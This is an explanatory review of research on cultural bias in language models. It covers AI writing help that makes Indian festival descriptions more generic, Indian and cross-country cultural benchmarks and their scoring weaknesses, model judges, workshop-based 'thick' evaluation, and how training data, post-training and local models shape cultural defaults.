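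Telling Sarvam-M that the writer was Indian made every first suggestion Indian but left the tone unchanged. The average similarity to unaided Indian essays was 0.559 with GPT-4o, 0.575 with Sarvam-M and 0.578 with Sarvam-M given that instruction. A model can evidently name the right festival and still describe it generically. But this is probably not an independent replication, because the unaided and GPT-4o groups are the same sizes as the Indian groups in the first experiment and may be the same people.

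In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, a separate team (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) adapted the tasks for 149 Indians and Americans. They also used GPT-4o and confirmed that Indians relied on it more. On average, it supplied 44% of Indians' text, compared with 18% of Americans'. About 43% of the food and festival essays mentioned community or celebration without much detail. One reduced Diwali to "enjoying traditional foods and spending time with family". Everyone in this study had AI suggestions, so we can't tell how many would have written like that without them.

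Gao and colleagues tested whether a warning would help by showing some participants, before they wrote, a chart of GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions about values, such as how much religion matters. In the group that saw the chart first, the model's share of the text was 24%, compared with 36% without a chart, and the essays were less alike (a similarity of 0.46, compared with 0.53). Two other groups answered the questions themselves before seeing the chart, and their essays were more alike than those written with no warning (0.58 and 0.60). The warning may help, but its effect seems to depend on details that nobody has explained yet.

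### Newer models and contrary results

The best test with 2026 models concerns office emails. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Sakai, Shoda and colleagues asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write to a boss in their own language. Each person wrote one email alone, one from a direct draft and one from an indirect, apologetic draft. The drafts came from GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

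The researchers counted apologies, hedges and similar markers per 100 words. The direct draft lowered the Japanese writers' count by 3.70, and the apologetic draft raised the American writers' count by 4.90. Drafts that suited the writer's culture changed the counts by only 0.23 and 0.53. A Japanese-style default would therefore presumably change American writing as much as an American-style default changes Japanese writing.

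Sakai and colleagues conclude that a culturally mismatched draft is more disruptive. This result is almost inevitable, because the draft's words made up at least 87% of the average final email in every group. When people keep nearly all of a draft, their writing changes most if the draft differs most from their own style. The researchers also picked the most contrasting drafts they could find, so everyday shifts are probably smaller.

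A language model can change what a text means even when asked only for light edits. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), three models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars, all written before ChatGPT. One student had written that the perks of such cars do not outweigh the cons. Asked to fix only the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the student's point by writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. Someone who asks a model to tidy the English in an account of a family ritual should therefore check that the meaning hasn't changed.

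AI help does not always make writing more uniform, however. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 American undergraduates write about unfamiliar technical topics. Essays by students who were allowed to use AI were no more alike than the others. Most of these students used ChatGPT to explain concepts, and fewer than a third asked it to draft text. Autocomplete, by contrast, shows every writer the model's wording at every pause. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), an analysis of 6,875 essays, found that AI made some features more uniform but increased the range of perspectives. With a more specific prompt, the arguments also varied more in depth. Neither study involved festivals, but both suggest that a writer who asks AI "What have I left out about my grandmother's puja?" may keep more of what is distinctive in their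 writing than one who keeps accepting autocomplete suggestions.

### After the help stops

Nobody appears to have spent months or years following people who describe their own traditions with AI. Studies of other writing have found different results on whether the effects last. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, a detector flagged more AI-written text in the first essays, but the difference was gone when the students wrote unaided a week later. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a seven-day experiment on creative tasks with a follow-up after 30 days, reported that people's work stayed more alike after they lost access to ChatGPT. The two results are compatible, because people could drop a model's phrases but keep its ideas.

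PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* describes a review that found a small but significant loss of variety in people's ideas outside the laboratory too.

A study of published papers over a longer period suggests that language models are not the only cause. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained a classifier to guess researchers' native languages from the English summaries of their papers. Its accuracy fell from 72.8% for papers up to 2015 to 63.3% for papers from 2023 to 2025. Most of the drop came before 2023, when machine translation was improving, and the later change was too small to distinguish from chance. But the traces of native language faded further when Utami and Sasano had recent models rewrite the summaries.

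### Back into the training text

Agarwal and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which people accept generic suggestions and publish the results, and developers then train the next models on them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) sampled more than 5 million pages. Almost none of those from before 2022 contained AI-generated text, but by August 2026 almost a quarter did. The share was higher in English than in other languages, and lowest among the pages most central to the web's network of links.

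The rest of the loop is unproven. The web study didn't trace which pages developers collect, and developers can filter or reweight what they find. No published study seems to have followed descriptions of a festival from one model, through people's writing, into another model.

In the invented town, processions open 60% of weddings but appear in 78% of a model's answers at the lower temperature. If a quarter of the next model's training texts come from this model and people write the rest as before, processions will appear in 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 78 = 64.5% of those texts. Repeating the cycle raises the figure to about two-thirds, where it levels off because people keep describing the meals and boat trips. If people also start to write as the model does, the share will keep growing.

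## Tests of cultural knowledge and what their scores mean

Developers can't read thousands of answers before every release to check whether a new model understands festivals better than the last one. They usually use a benchmark instead, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Strong models score above 95% on some cultural benchmarks and below 40% on others, and much of that difference comes from how people wrote and chose the questions.

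### One custom, four kinds of test

Many Tamil families begin Diwali with an oil bath before dawn. The invented items below show how each main kind of test would check whether a model knows this.

One multiple-choice item reads, "How do Tamil families traditionally begin Diwali?" and has four options: taking an oil bath, putting garlands on dogs, worshipping Kali at midnight or breaking a fast. Software checks which option the model assigns the highest probability to. Marking is instant, but the right answer is included in the model's input. The model can also choose it by elimination if it has learned that garlanding dogs is a Nepali custom and worshipping Kali at midnight is a Bengali one.

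A short-answer item is the same question without the options, and a person or a program compares the reply with answers that local people gave. Guessing rarely works, but the list of accepted answers may omit correct ones. For example, "They rub sesame oil into their hair and wash" is correct but shares only one word with the accepted answer "oil bath".

An expert rubric suits longer answers. The expert writes a harder question, such as "Why does my grandmother in Madurai insist on a bath before sunrise on Diwali?", and lists what a good answer needs. Suppose a model describes the bath well but says that it celebrates Rama's return:

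| What the answer should do | Points | Done? |
|---|---|---|
| Describe an oil bath before dawn | 4 | Yes |
| Connect it with the defeat of the demon Narakasura | 3 | No |
| Mention that people liken it to bathing in the Ganges | 2 | Yes |
| Avoid explaining it by Rama's return | 1 | No |

The answer earns 6 points out of 10. The multiple-choice item would have given the same model full marks.

In a rewriting test, the model adapts a text from one culture for another, such as "Emma opens 6 presents on Christmas morning and 9 after lunch. How many does she open?" A superficial version for Tamil readers changes only Emma to Meena and Christmas to Diwali. In a better version, Meena lights 6 sparklers after her oil bath and 9 more in the evening. One scoring method counts how many of the replacements appear on a list of Indian items. The superficial version gets two out of two, while the better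 version gets only two out of three if the list lacks sparklers.

### Three tests of India

*SANSKRITI* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents 21,853 multiple-choice questions about India's 28 states and eight union territories. The questions cover sixteen topics, with the most on tourism, festivals and history and the fewest on medicine, transport, sports and nightlife. Forty annotators wrote them from Wikipedia, the Times of India, Google's arts and culture site, the customs website Ritiriwaz and the travel site Holidify. They worked in four teams, one for each type of question, and a different team checked each team's work.

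The table shows the percentage of correct answers for a strong, a middling and a very small model:

| Question type | What the model must identify | GPT-4o | Mistral 7B | SmolLM 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | A fact, such as what a *pandal* is | 96 | 81 | 16 |
| Country | The country a custom belongs to | 93 | 80 | 13 |
| Association | The cultural setting of an item | 82 | 58 | 18 |
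| State | The Indian state a custom belongs to | 80 | 61 | 18 |

GPT-4o had the highest overall score, 87%, and SmolLM the lowest, 16%. Two models built in India, Navarasa 2.0 and OpenHathi, scored 40% and 32%. Models did relatively well on Delhi and Maharashtra and poorly on Bihar, Jharkhand and north-eastern states such as Sikkim and Tripura. They also did well on medicine and religion and worse on costume, food and art. On the professional examinations in *BhashaBench V1*, however, GPT-4o got only about 60% of the Ayurveda questions right, so questions on the same broad topic evidently can differ widely in difficulty. All the models Maji and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier.

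OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test that relies on experts instead of websites. A group of 261 Indian specialists, including journalists, poets, a scholar of Odishan temples and a chess grandmaster, wrote 2,278 questions in 12 languages. Each question has an English translation, an ideal answer and a rubric with weighted points. Other experts reviewed the questions, and a language model marks the answers. GPT-5, which is now an old model, scored below 40%, according to the news site Parameter.

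*DIWALI* (Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar, 2025) tested language models on rewriting text. Its dataset covers far more than the festival, with 8,817 culturally specific items from India's 36 states and territories, including 1,419 foods and 1,105 dances. GPT-4o compiled lists using web searches, and one of the researchers checked every item against its source and at least one other.

Sahoo and colleagues then asked seven small models to adapt 1,319 American school maths problems, along with some dialogues and stories, for Indian readers. With an English prompt, the share of replacements that exactly matched an item on the list ranged from 48% for Gemma 2 9B to 93% for Llama 3.2 1B. Most of the adaptations were shallow. Llama 3.1 8B changed the opening of one problem from "Billy sells DVDs. He has 8 customers on Tuesday" to "Rohan sells CDs. He has 8 customers on Diwali."

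The researchers object that selling CDs has no meaningful connection with Diwali. That seems harsh, since people in three of India's five regions told Madhusudan and colleagues that Diwali is the time of year with the most discounts. Gemma 2 9B kept "Tuesday" and lost credit for not adapting the event, although it was told to add festivals only where they suited the context. The foods that the smaller Gemma 2 2B chose are stronger evidence of a problem, because they came mainly from Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh, Maharashtra and Punjab, and none came from the north-east.

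### Tests that compare countries

*BLEnD* (2024) tests knowledge of everyday life in 16 countries and regions, in 13 languages. It has about 15,000 short-answer questions and 37,600 multiple-choice ones. The questions were collected, filtered and translated before local people answered them, and the answers were then combined. In the multiple-choice questions, the wrong options are answers that people in other countries gave to the same question. Models' accuracy on the short-answer questions fell as low as 12.18% for a less represented culture.

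On the multiple-choice half, the best system in *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a research competition that used these questions, got 98.5% right overall. GPT-4.1, an ordinary model from 2025, scored 97% for Britain and 77% for Ethiopia. The questions have been public for two years, so newer systems may have been trained on some of the answers.

*CulturalBench* (2024) has 1,696 questions on 17 topics, each checked by five people. In its comparison of benchmarks, OpenAI's o1 had the highest score on *CulturalBench*, 61.4%, while GPT-4 scored 85.5% on *BLEnD*. The comparison lists no human checks of *BLEnD*'s final questions. *CulturalBench* was designed to be difficult. *CulturalTeaming* (2024) describes one-hour workshops in which 45 people tried to write questions that a model would get wrong, using an AI assistant to help revise each attempt. The workshops produced the first 252 *CulturalBench*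 questions, which cover 34 cultures.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these benchmarks, tests whether a model notices a problem that nobody has pointed out. It covers ten countries, each in one language. In Türkiye, for example, throwing away bread is disrespectful. A user planning to clear out a kitchen might mention partway through the plan that the old bread will go in the bin. The model passes if it recognises the taboo while helping with the plan.

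A model with web search proposed the taboos, and another model screened them. Two native speakers per country, each with at least 15 years' residence there, then made the final selection. They chose 20 taboos and legal pitfalls per country and five scenarios for each, which makes 1,000 scenarios in all. The topics include gifts, food, funerals and forms of address, but not festivals as such. These are the percentages of relevant replies that recognised the problem:

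| Model | India | France | South Korea | United States | All ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 67 | 89 | 90 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58 | 72 | 88 | 87 | 72.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 64 | 81 | 87 | 68.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 58 | 75 | 85 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47 | 62 | 88 | 79 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 41 | 58 | 73 | 84 | 60.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 33 | 36 | 44 | 70 | 42.8 |
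| Grok 4.20 | 14 | 20 | 31 | 56 | 25.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6 | 11 | 18 | 32 | 13.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 13 | 11 | 25 | 11.5 |

India (37.7%) and Türkiye (38.5%) had the lowest averages. France (46.1%) and Spain (47.2%) scored below South Korea, Japan and Indonesia, so the clear advantage is for the United States rather than for Western countries in general. India's low score may also be partly due to language, since Choi and colleagues tested it only in Hindi. When they translated the scenarios into English, scores rose for the countries with non-European languages. Most of the 27 models built for particular countries scored below 15%, and several scored zero.

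Choi and colleagues also wrote short messages that contained only the mistake, such as a user announcing that they will throw out bread. The ten models recognised 83.2% of these mistakes, compared with 49.9% when the mistakes were part of a longer task. In a study of taboos, He and colleagues found a similar gap. The drop shows how much a good score on isolated questions can overstate how well a chatbot will perform during another task.

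### Guessing, option order and small samples

A model that picks at random on a test with four options should get about 25%. If it can answer a share *k* of the questions and picks at random on the rest, its score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which gives *k* = (4*s* − 1)/3. GPT-4o's 87% on *SANSKRITI* corresponds to a *k* of about 83%, Mistral 7B's 70% to 60%, and OpenHathi's 32% to only 9%. SmolLM's 16% is worse than picking at random, so it probably had trouble with the format as well as with Indian culture.

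The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea, but a model can often rule out some of the wrong options. In *BLEnD*, these come from other countries, so a model that has never read about Ethiopian breakfasts may get a question right by recognising the Korean, British and Mexican ones. Every question in *SANSKRITI* concerns Indian culture, so a program that always answered "India" to its country questions would presumably get nearly all of them right and beat GPT-4o's 93%.

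The order and form of the options can also affect a model's answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions with answers on a four-point scale. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human surveys, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

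In another experiment, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save lives in one country or another. It appeared to value some nationalities above others when it had to choose, as an earlier study had reported, but it answered "no preference" every time that option was available.

Those questions have no correct answer, so they constrain a model's reply less than a factual question does. A model that has reliably learned about the oil bath should choose it wherever it appears in the list. One that has learned it less reliably might favour the first option, and its score would then depend partly on where the test's makers put the right answer. They could ask each question four times, with the right answer in each position once, and give credit only for four correct replies. A model that always picked the first option would then score zero, and one that guessed at random would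 pass 1 question in 256. Khan and colleagues do not regard such tests as worthless, but they recommend that researchers publish their plans before running a test and try to disprove their own results.

Some differences between models are too small to be meaningful. Choi and colleagues use 100 scenarios per country, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. But each taboo appears in five scenarios, and a model that has no information about a taboo will probably fail all five. If that always happened, the test would have only 20 independent questions per country, and the margin would be about 22 points. Gemini's five-point lead over Claude Opus for India could easily be chance, but the gap between either model and Llama 4 Maverick is unlikely to be.

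The choice of questions also lowers the scores. OpenAI kept a question only if most of its strongest models failed it, so those models were guaranteed low scores. GPT-5's score below 40% therefore means that it failed many questions that earlier models also failed, not that it gets most questions about India wrong. OpenAI warns that this selection could put its own models at a disadvantage against competitors'. It also warns against comparing scores across languages, because each language has different questions.

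This kind of selection can make a model appear to improve when it hasn't learned anything. A model that answers a question well half the time may fail it during selection and pass it when someone repeats the test.

### Travel sites and national averages

Questions written from a travel site test whether a model knows what travel writers say. GPT-4o missed one *SANSKRITI* question whose options included both "Land of the Himalayas" and "Abode of the Gods". Both are slogans, and a resident might reasonably accept either. A source passage on the history of Bihar begins with the *Ramayana* and names the birthplace of Rama's wife, Sita. A careful model that treated this as legend could be marked wrong on questions based on the passage.

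The dataset that Sahoo and colleagues built shows even more clearly how it was collected. It has 84 festivals for Goa and nine for Maharashtra, a state with roughly eighty times as many people. For 25 of the 36 states and territories, it lists exactly ten rituals each. Ten is a natural length for a list that a model writes on request, but so many places are unlikely to have exactly ten rituals. A model that replaces an American ritual with a real local one missing from the list may get no credit.

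Sahoo and colleagues report that scores were far higher with their list than with an older one, and they take this as evidence that theirs is more sensitive. Llama 2 7B's score, for instance, rose from 3% to 86%. But a longer list will always match more replacements, so higher scores alone don't show that the list is more sensitive.

The tests also simplify the boundaries between cultures. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reviews the limitations that researchers acknowledged in 57 papers about culture and language technology. Of these papers, 36% used nationality to separate cultures, and in 28% the researchers conceded that their categories were too coarse to capture variation within a group.

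Treating India as one culture is a serious fault in tests about festivals. Madhusudan and colleagues found almost no questions about festivals and rituals on which all five regions agreed, so a single answer key for India would be wrong in at least one region for nearly every question. Dividing the country into states helps, but Assam alone has Bodo, Rabha and Karbi communities with different customs, and Sahoo and colleagues list them all under the state. The Indian part of *XL-SafetyBench* is entirely in Hindi, which most Tamils don't speak at home.

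### How well model judges agree with people

Multiple-choice tests can be scored against an answer key, without a judge. For longer answers, researchers usually use a language model as the judge, and how well it agrees with people depends heavily on what it is asked to decide.

Choi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to judge whether a reply recognised the taboo. On 350 replies from seven countries, its judgements matched those of human annotators 87.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.75. That is accurate enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to rank Gemini 3.1 Pro above Claude Opus 4.6 with confidence, because the two are only 3.4 points apart and GPT-5.2's judgements differed from the annotators' on about one reply in eight. The researchers did not check GPT-5.2's judgements against human ones for France, Indonesia or Türkiye.

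Sahoo and colleagues asked their judges a vaguer question, how culturally relevant a rewritten problem was on a scale from 0 to 5. The judges were two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Five Indians from different states rated 50 rewritten problems from each model on the same scale. The last column of the table gives the share of replacements that matched the list exactly:

| Model that rewrote the problems | People | Llama judge | Mistral judge | List match |
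|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.68 | 3.18 | 3.25 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.53 | 3.24 | 3.27 | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.32 | 3.07 | 3.29 | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.24 | 3.56 | 3.35 | 56% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.98 | 3.40 | 3.17 | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.93 | 3.15 | 3.20 | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.75 | 2.71 | 3.21 | 93% |

Both judges scored every model higher than the human raters did, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. The Mistral judge gave all the models nearly the same score, with its own rewrites scoring highest. Llama 3.2 1B, which the human raters scored by far the worst, had the highest list score. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between list scores and human ratings was about −0.64. This could be chance with so few models, but it gives no reason to trust the list.

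Sahoo and colleagues showed their raters an example of bad adaptation that suggests how this can happen. A problem about rose bushes becomes one in which Ramesh plants three "gulab jamun plants", each with 25 gulab jamuns that have eight thorns apiece. Gulab jamun is a fried sweet in syrup, and *gulab* means rose. The replacements are all Indian, so a program that checks words against a list would probably accept them.

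The human ratings are also an imperfect standard. Agreement between pairs of raters ranged from a kappa of 0.21 to 0.59, depending on the model they were rating. Their instructions may have contributed to the disagreement. In the examples, a problem about coins with only the name changed earned 2 points, while a problem about sleep with only the names changed earned 5 because nothing else needed changing. This distinction is sensible, but raters could easily draw the line in different places.

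Judges seem to do better with narrow questions, such as whether a reply mentions the bread, than with overall quality. But GPT-5.2 is also a much stronger model than the two small judges, so the comparison can't separate the effect of narrower questions from that of a stronger judge. Breaking an expert's opinion into small yes-or-no criteria, as OpenAI did, should make marking easier. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a figure for how often the judge agrees with the experts, and whoever wrote the rubric still chose the criteria.

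### When insiders disagree

Benchmarks usually need one answer. To get it, *CulturalBench* took a majority vote among annotators. Choi and colleagues discarded any candidate that either of a country's two annotators considered invalid. Sahoo and colleagues averaged the ratings. These methods make a test more consistent, but they can also remove the variety it should be measuring.

Suppose one person in five follows a particular custom, and five randomly chosen annotators vote on which custom is correct. The chance that at least three of them follow it is about 6%. In the other 94% of cases, the test will either mark a model wrong for describing the minority's custom or have no majority answer to the question. A test-maker can avoid this by accepting every answer that a local person gave, but then a model that always names the most common custom will never lose a mark.

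In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) argue that an evaluation should record such disagreements. They borrow the word "thick" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink reports that one eye closed, while a thick one explains whether it was a signal, a flirtation or a joke. Similarly, a thin evaluation checks whether an object is correct, while a thick one considers what the whole picture means to the people it portrays.

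The four researchers, all at Google, worked with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. The participants wrote prompts about their own cultures and commented on the resulting images alone. They then discussed them in workshops of about four hours. The researchers sorted their complaints into five kinds:

| Kind of fault | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The model could not draw the Lotus Tower in Sri Lanka |
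| Missingness | Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, had no beaches |
| Specificity | Saris looked northern Indian, not Marathi |
| Coherence | A Sinhalese new year scene had Tamil clothes and Chinese-looking lanterns |
| Connotation | All the men in pictures of Pakistan had beards |

A question bank can test for the first kind of fault, because there is only one Lotus Tower. It would have difficulty testing for the last kind, because many Pakistani men do have beards and no single picture is wrong. Text has similar faults. The invented sentence about a million trembling flames would pass a fact-check, and people who celebrate Diwali would need to discuss it to bring out what bothers them about it.

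The workshops also showed that insiders may know little about each other's practices. One Pakistani participant described ten days of celebrations for Nauroz, the new year festival, with contests in which people knock eggs together. Another knew it as a gathering with music and sports, and a third had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi. An Indian participant said that Mumbai celebrates Ganesh Chaturthi, the festival of the elephant-headed god Ganesha, on a far larger scale than Bangalore does. These accounts are compatible, and a good answer key would record which people follow each practice.

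Other disagreements were about what a picture should show. Some Pakistani participants wanted fewer women in traditional clothes because they thought such pictures made the country look backward. Another replied that a picture should represent the culture "as opposed to a small minority of women". Adding more annotators would not settle this argument, because both sides know what Pakistani women wear. A developer has to decide what to show, and a test can only show that people disagree.

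Participants also found some of their knowledge hard to put into words. When the researchers asked why a picture was wrong, several could only say that it had a certain "vibe". An expert writing a rubric may have the same difficulty.

### The price of thick evaluation

The workshops took almost 150 hours of participants' time, not counting recruitment, translation and the analysis by four researchers. They produced categories and quotations but no score for comparing models. For *SANSKRITI*, Maji and colleagues paid annotators $1.20 for every ten questions they wrote and $0.60 for every ten they checked. At those rates, all 21,853 questions would have cost about $3,900, and anyone can run them on a new model within hours.

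Qadri and colleagues accept that their method is hard to scale and do not claim that their findings apply elsewhere. They tested only images and leave open how to run such workshops for text. A confident speaker can also distort a group discussion by persuading the others. The researchers consider this influence useful because people learn from one another, but it means that a different group might judge the same image differently.

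They want thick evaluation to complement thin tests, not replace them. A developer could hold workshops once to learn what bothers people, then turn the complaints into criteria that a model judge can apply to every new release. Bhagat and colleagues did something similar for *TALES*, turning group discussions into categories of error and then into a question bank. This process would still miss complaints that nobody can put into words, so someone would have to repeat the workshops from time to time.

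### Is culture a list of facts?

Zhou and colleagues object to question banks on more fundamental grounds. They argue that culture is something people do together, not a set of facts about them, and that facts collected from what people write are mainly stereotypes.

Their argument starts with the word "pop", which many people in the American Midwest use for a fizzy drink, so it can reveal where a speaker comes from. Once others notice this, "Midwesterners say pop" becomes a well-known saying, and people can repeat it, joke about it or put on the accent. The saying can outlive the habit. For example, people still describe Pittsburghers in terms of the city's industrial, working-class past, although many residents now work in hospitals and universities.

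People seldom write down habits that nobody has remarked on. A researcher who collects statements of the form "In this group, people believe this" therefore learns what the writers think of the group, and those writers may be tourists or emigrants describing culture shock. A question bank about festivals built from such statements would contain plenty about lamps and legends and very little about who washes the dishes, so a model could answer every question correctly and still describe Diwali as a tourist would.

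Zhou and colleagues suggest that most developers should aim for localisation, which means adapting a product for a particular group of users, as software companies already do when they translate menus. A recipe app needs information on which ingredients a cook can substitute, and a shopping assistant must not buy food that breaks the user's religious rules. Developers can test those things directly, without first deciding what Indian culture is. The suggestion is less helpful for a general chatbot, because its users might ask about anything from anywhere.

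Benchmark builders concede much of this. Maji and colleagues list the lack of reasoning questions among their limitations. Sahoo and colleagues say researchers use stand-ins such as regions, foods and festivals because culture is hard to define. They defend their own approach mainly by its scale. An earlier project, DOSA, involved 260 people from 19 Indian states in a game designed to draw out local knowledge, and it produced 615 items. Sahoo and colleagues consider such methods rich but hard to extend to the whole country, and their own list is fourteen times as long. Whether the extra length justifies the loss of local judgement depends on the use. A long list helps find which regions a model ignores, but it is a poor way to decide whether a rewritten story feels right.

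Newer tests also answer part of the objection. Choi and colleagues do not ask models to recite taboos, and OpenAI's experts wrote questions that require explanations. Zhou and colleagues themselves accept that collected facts can be useful if researchers make clear whose view the facts represent.

The objection is weakest for plain misstatements. Women at Bathukamma dance around flowers, not a pool, whatever one's theory of culture. A model that gets such questions wrong is likely to mislead people who ask about the festival, so a low score on a well-made test is a warning. A high score supports a much narrower conclusion, that the model can pick out or produce the fact when someone asks for it. The model may do worse when nobody asks, as the 33-point drop measured by Choi and colleagues shows.

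## Why the defaults arise and what changes them

A model may leave Kali Puja out of an answer about Diwali because its training data contained very little about Kali Puja. Or the data may have covered it well, but post-training made other answers more likely. The model may also be able to describe Kali Puja but omit it because the question didn't mention Bengal. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, so the most useful evidence comes from experiments that change one thing and measure the effect.

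### Training text

The usual explanation is that models learn mostly from text by Western writers. If scarcity of non-Western text were the whole problem, a model should handle a dish or a town better the more often it appears in the training data. Naous and Xu (2025) tested this in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, using 58,086 names of people, places, foods and other things from Arab and Western cultures, each in Arabic and in English.

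In one task, models filled a gap in a sentence that only an Arab item could suit, such as one about visiting an Arab city. The score was the share of comparisons in which a model gave a Western item a higher probability than an Arab one. The models nearly always did better in English than in Arabic, although food and drink remained difficult in both. In another task, they had to pick the item out of a passage. These are the percentages that Llama 3.3 70B got right:

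| Items | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Sports clubs | 68.6 | 79.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| Places | 80.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Food | 84.1 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |

A language model can adapt better to Arab culture in English than in Arabic, partly because many Arabic names have more than one meaning. The Arabic name of the dish *makloube*, for example, also means "flipped", whereas "lasagna" written in Arabic letters has no second meaning. In Arabic, accuracy dropped for names that appear more than a million times in a large collection of web pages, because many of them are also ordinary words. The largest models identified barely 70% of common Arab place names that have a second meaning, but nearly 90% of those that don't. Other languages that use the Arabic script add to the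 confusion. For example, the name of a Moroccan town is also the Persian word for "weight".

The way software divides text into tokens makes this worse. It usually gives a very common word its own token, so the dish and the adjective are identical in the model's input. Models did better on names that were split into several tokens. Those with very large Arabic vocabularies, which turn more words into single tokens, did worse on one-token names than those with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies.

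Models also did poorly on rare names, so scarcity still matters. Naous and Xu had to estimate name frequencies from a public collection of text, because the developers keep their training text secret. Recognising a name is very different from describing a ritual, but some festivals could also be hard for models because their names have more than one meaning. Pongal, for instance, is both the Tamil harvest festival and the rice dish cooked for it.

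Models that answer questions about pictures allow a more direct test. In *See It from My Perspective*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) built several by connecting the same image software to different language models. These included Llama 2, which Meta had trained mainly on English text, and Baichuan 2, which had been trained on a similar amount of text in English and Chinese. They divided each system's accuracy on Western examples by its accuracy on East Asian ones, so a score of 1 means equal accuracy and 2 means the system was twice as accurate on Western examples.

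The systems with the bilingual language model had a smaller Western advantage, even when the prompts were in English. Chinese prompts also reduced it, but much more when the language model had learned from a lot of Chinese text. Adding Chinese only later, when the researchers connected pictures to language, did not make up for a lack of it in pretraining. Different companies made the two language models, so they differ in more than their mix of languages, and the tests used photographs and paintings rather than descriptions of festivals. Still, this is the best evidence here that pretraining text affects a model's cultural lean.

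### Before and after post-training

In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The developers then adjust the language model until its answers score well. If most raters like the same sort of answer, the language model will learn to give it to everyone.

*Whose Norms?* (2026) tested models before and after post-training, using situations in which a cultural norm conflicts with someone's personal preference. Post-training made Llama much more likely to allow the preference and Qwen slightly more likely, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norm. The direction of the effect therefore varies by model and presumably depends on what each developer rewards.

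*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further, calling training on human ratings a "bias amplifier" that can turn a mild bias into active suppression of authentic but politically awkward answers. This claim is an interpretation based partly on a puzzling result for Qwen. The mixed results in *Whose Norms?* suggest that any such amplification varies between developers.

Researchers have also tried to correct the defaults by training models further on material from a particular culture. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) found that this raised models' agreement with the target groups by 1.7 points (Gemma 2) to 11.9 points (Mistral), but sharply reduced the variety of their answers. In the invented town where 60% of weddings begin with a procession, a model trained this way would learn that residents favour processions and stop mentioning the boat trips. *Cultural Misalignment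 in Large Language Models* found that training for one culture moved the bias onto other cultures instead of removing it.

The benefit may also be very small. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) describes adding culture-rich examples to an already post-trained model. Accuracy changed by −5.0 to +0.2 points on five benchmarks covering cultural knowledge, social norms, bias, mathematics and general knowledge.

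Another approach is to change the reward model. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) balanced the preferences of different groups in seven countries and improved the reward model for minority groups by up to 7 points. The improved model better predicts what those groups like, but this doesn't establish whether a chatbot trained with it would describe their festivals better.

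### Local languages and local developers

Asking in a local language changes the default, but the direction depends on the language. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, wrote 100 questions about festivals, food, manners and daily habits in both English and Chinese. When they asked in Chinese, 38% to 48% of the ordinary answers leaned towards East Asia, and 8% to 14% still leaned towards the West. They conclude that Chinese prompts shift the bias without removing it. Many users would call this an improvement, since someone who asks in Chinese how people celebrate the new year probably wants to hear about the Lunar New Year.

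Building a model locally has been more disappointing. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal and colleagues compared six models made for Indian users with six general ones, including GPT-4o. Developers had built several of the Indian models by training an existing foreign model further, so it is possible to compare each with a version of the original. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions from *CulturalBench*:

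| Original model | Indian model | Questions about India | Questions about the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Gajendra | 57 → 45 | 69 → 59 |
| Llama 2 7B | Airavata | 57 → 52 | 69 → 70 |
| Gemma 7B | Aryabhatta | 50 → 53 | 82 → 74 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | Sarvam-M | 81 → 79 | 92 → 87 |

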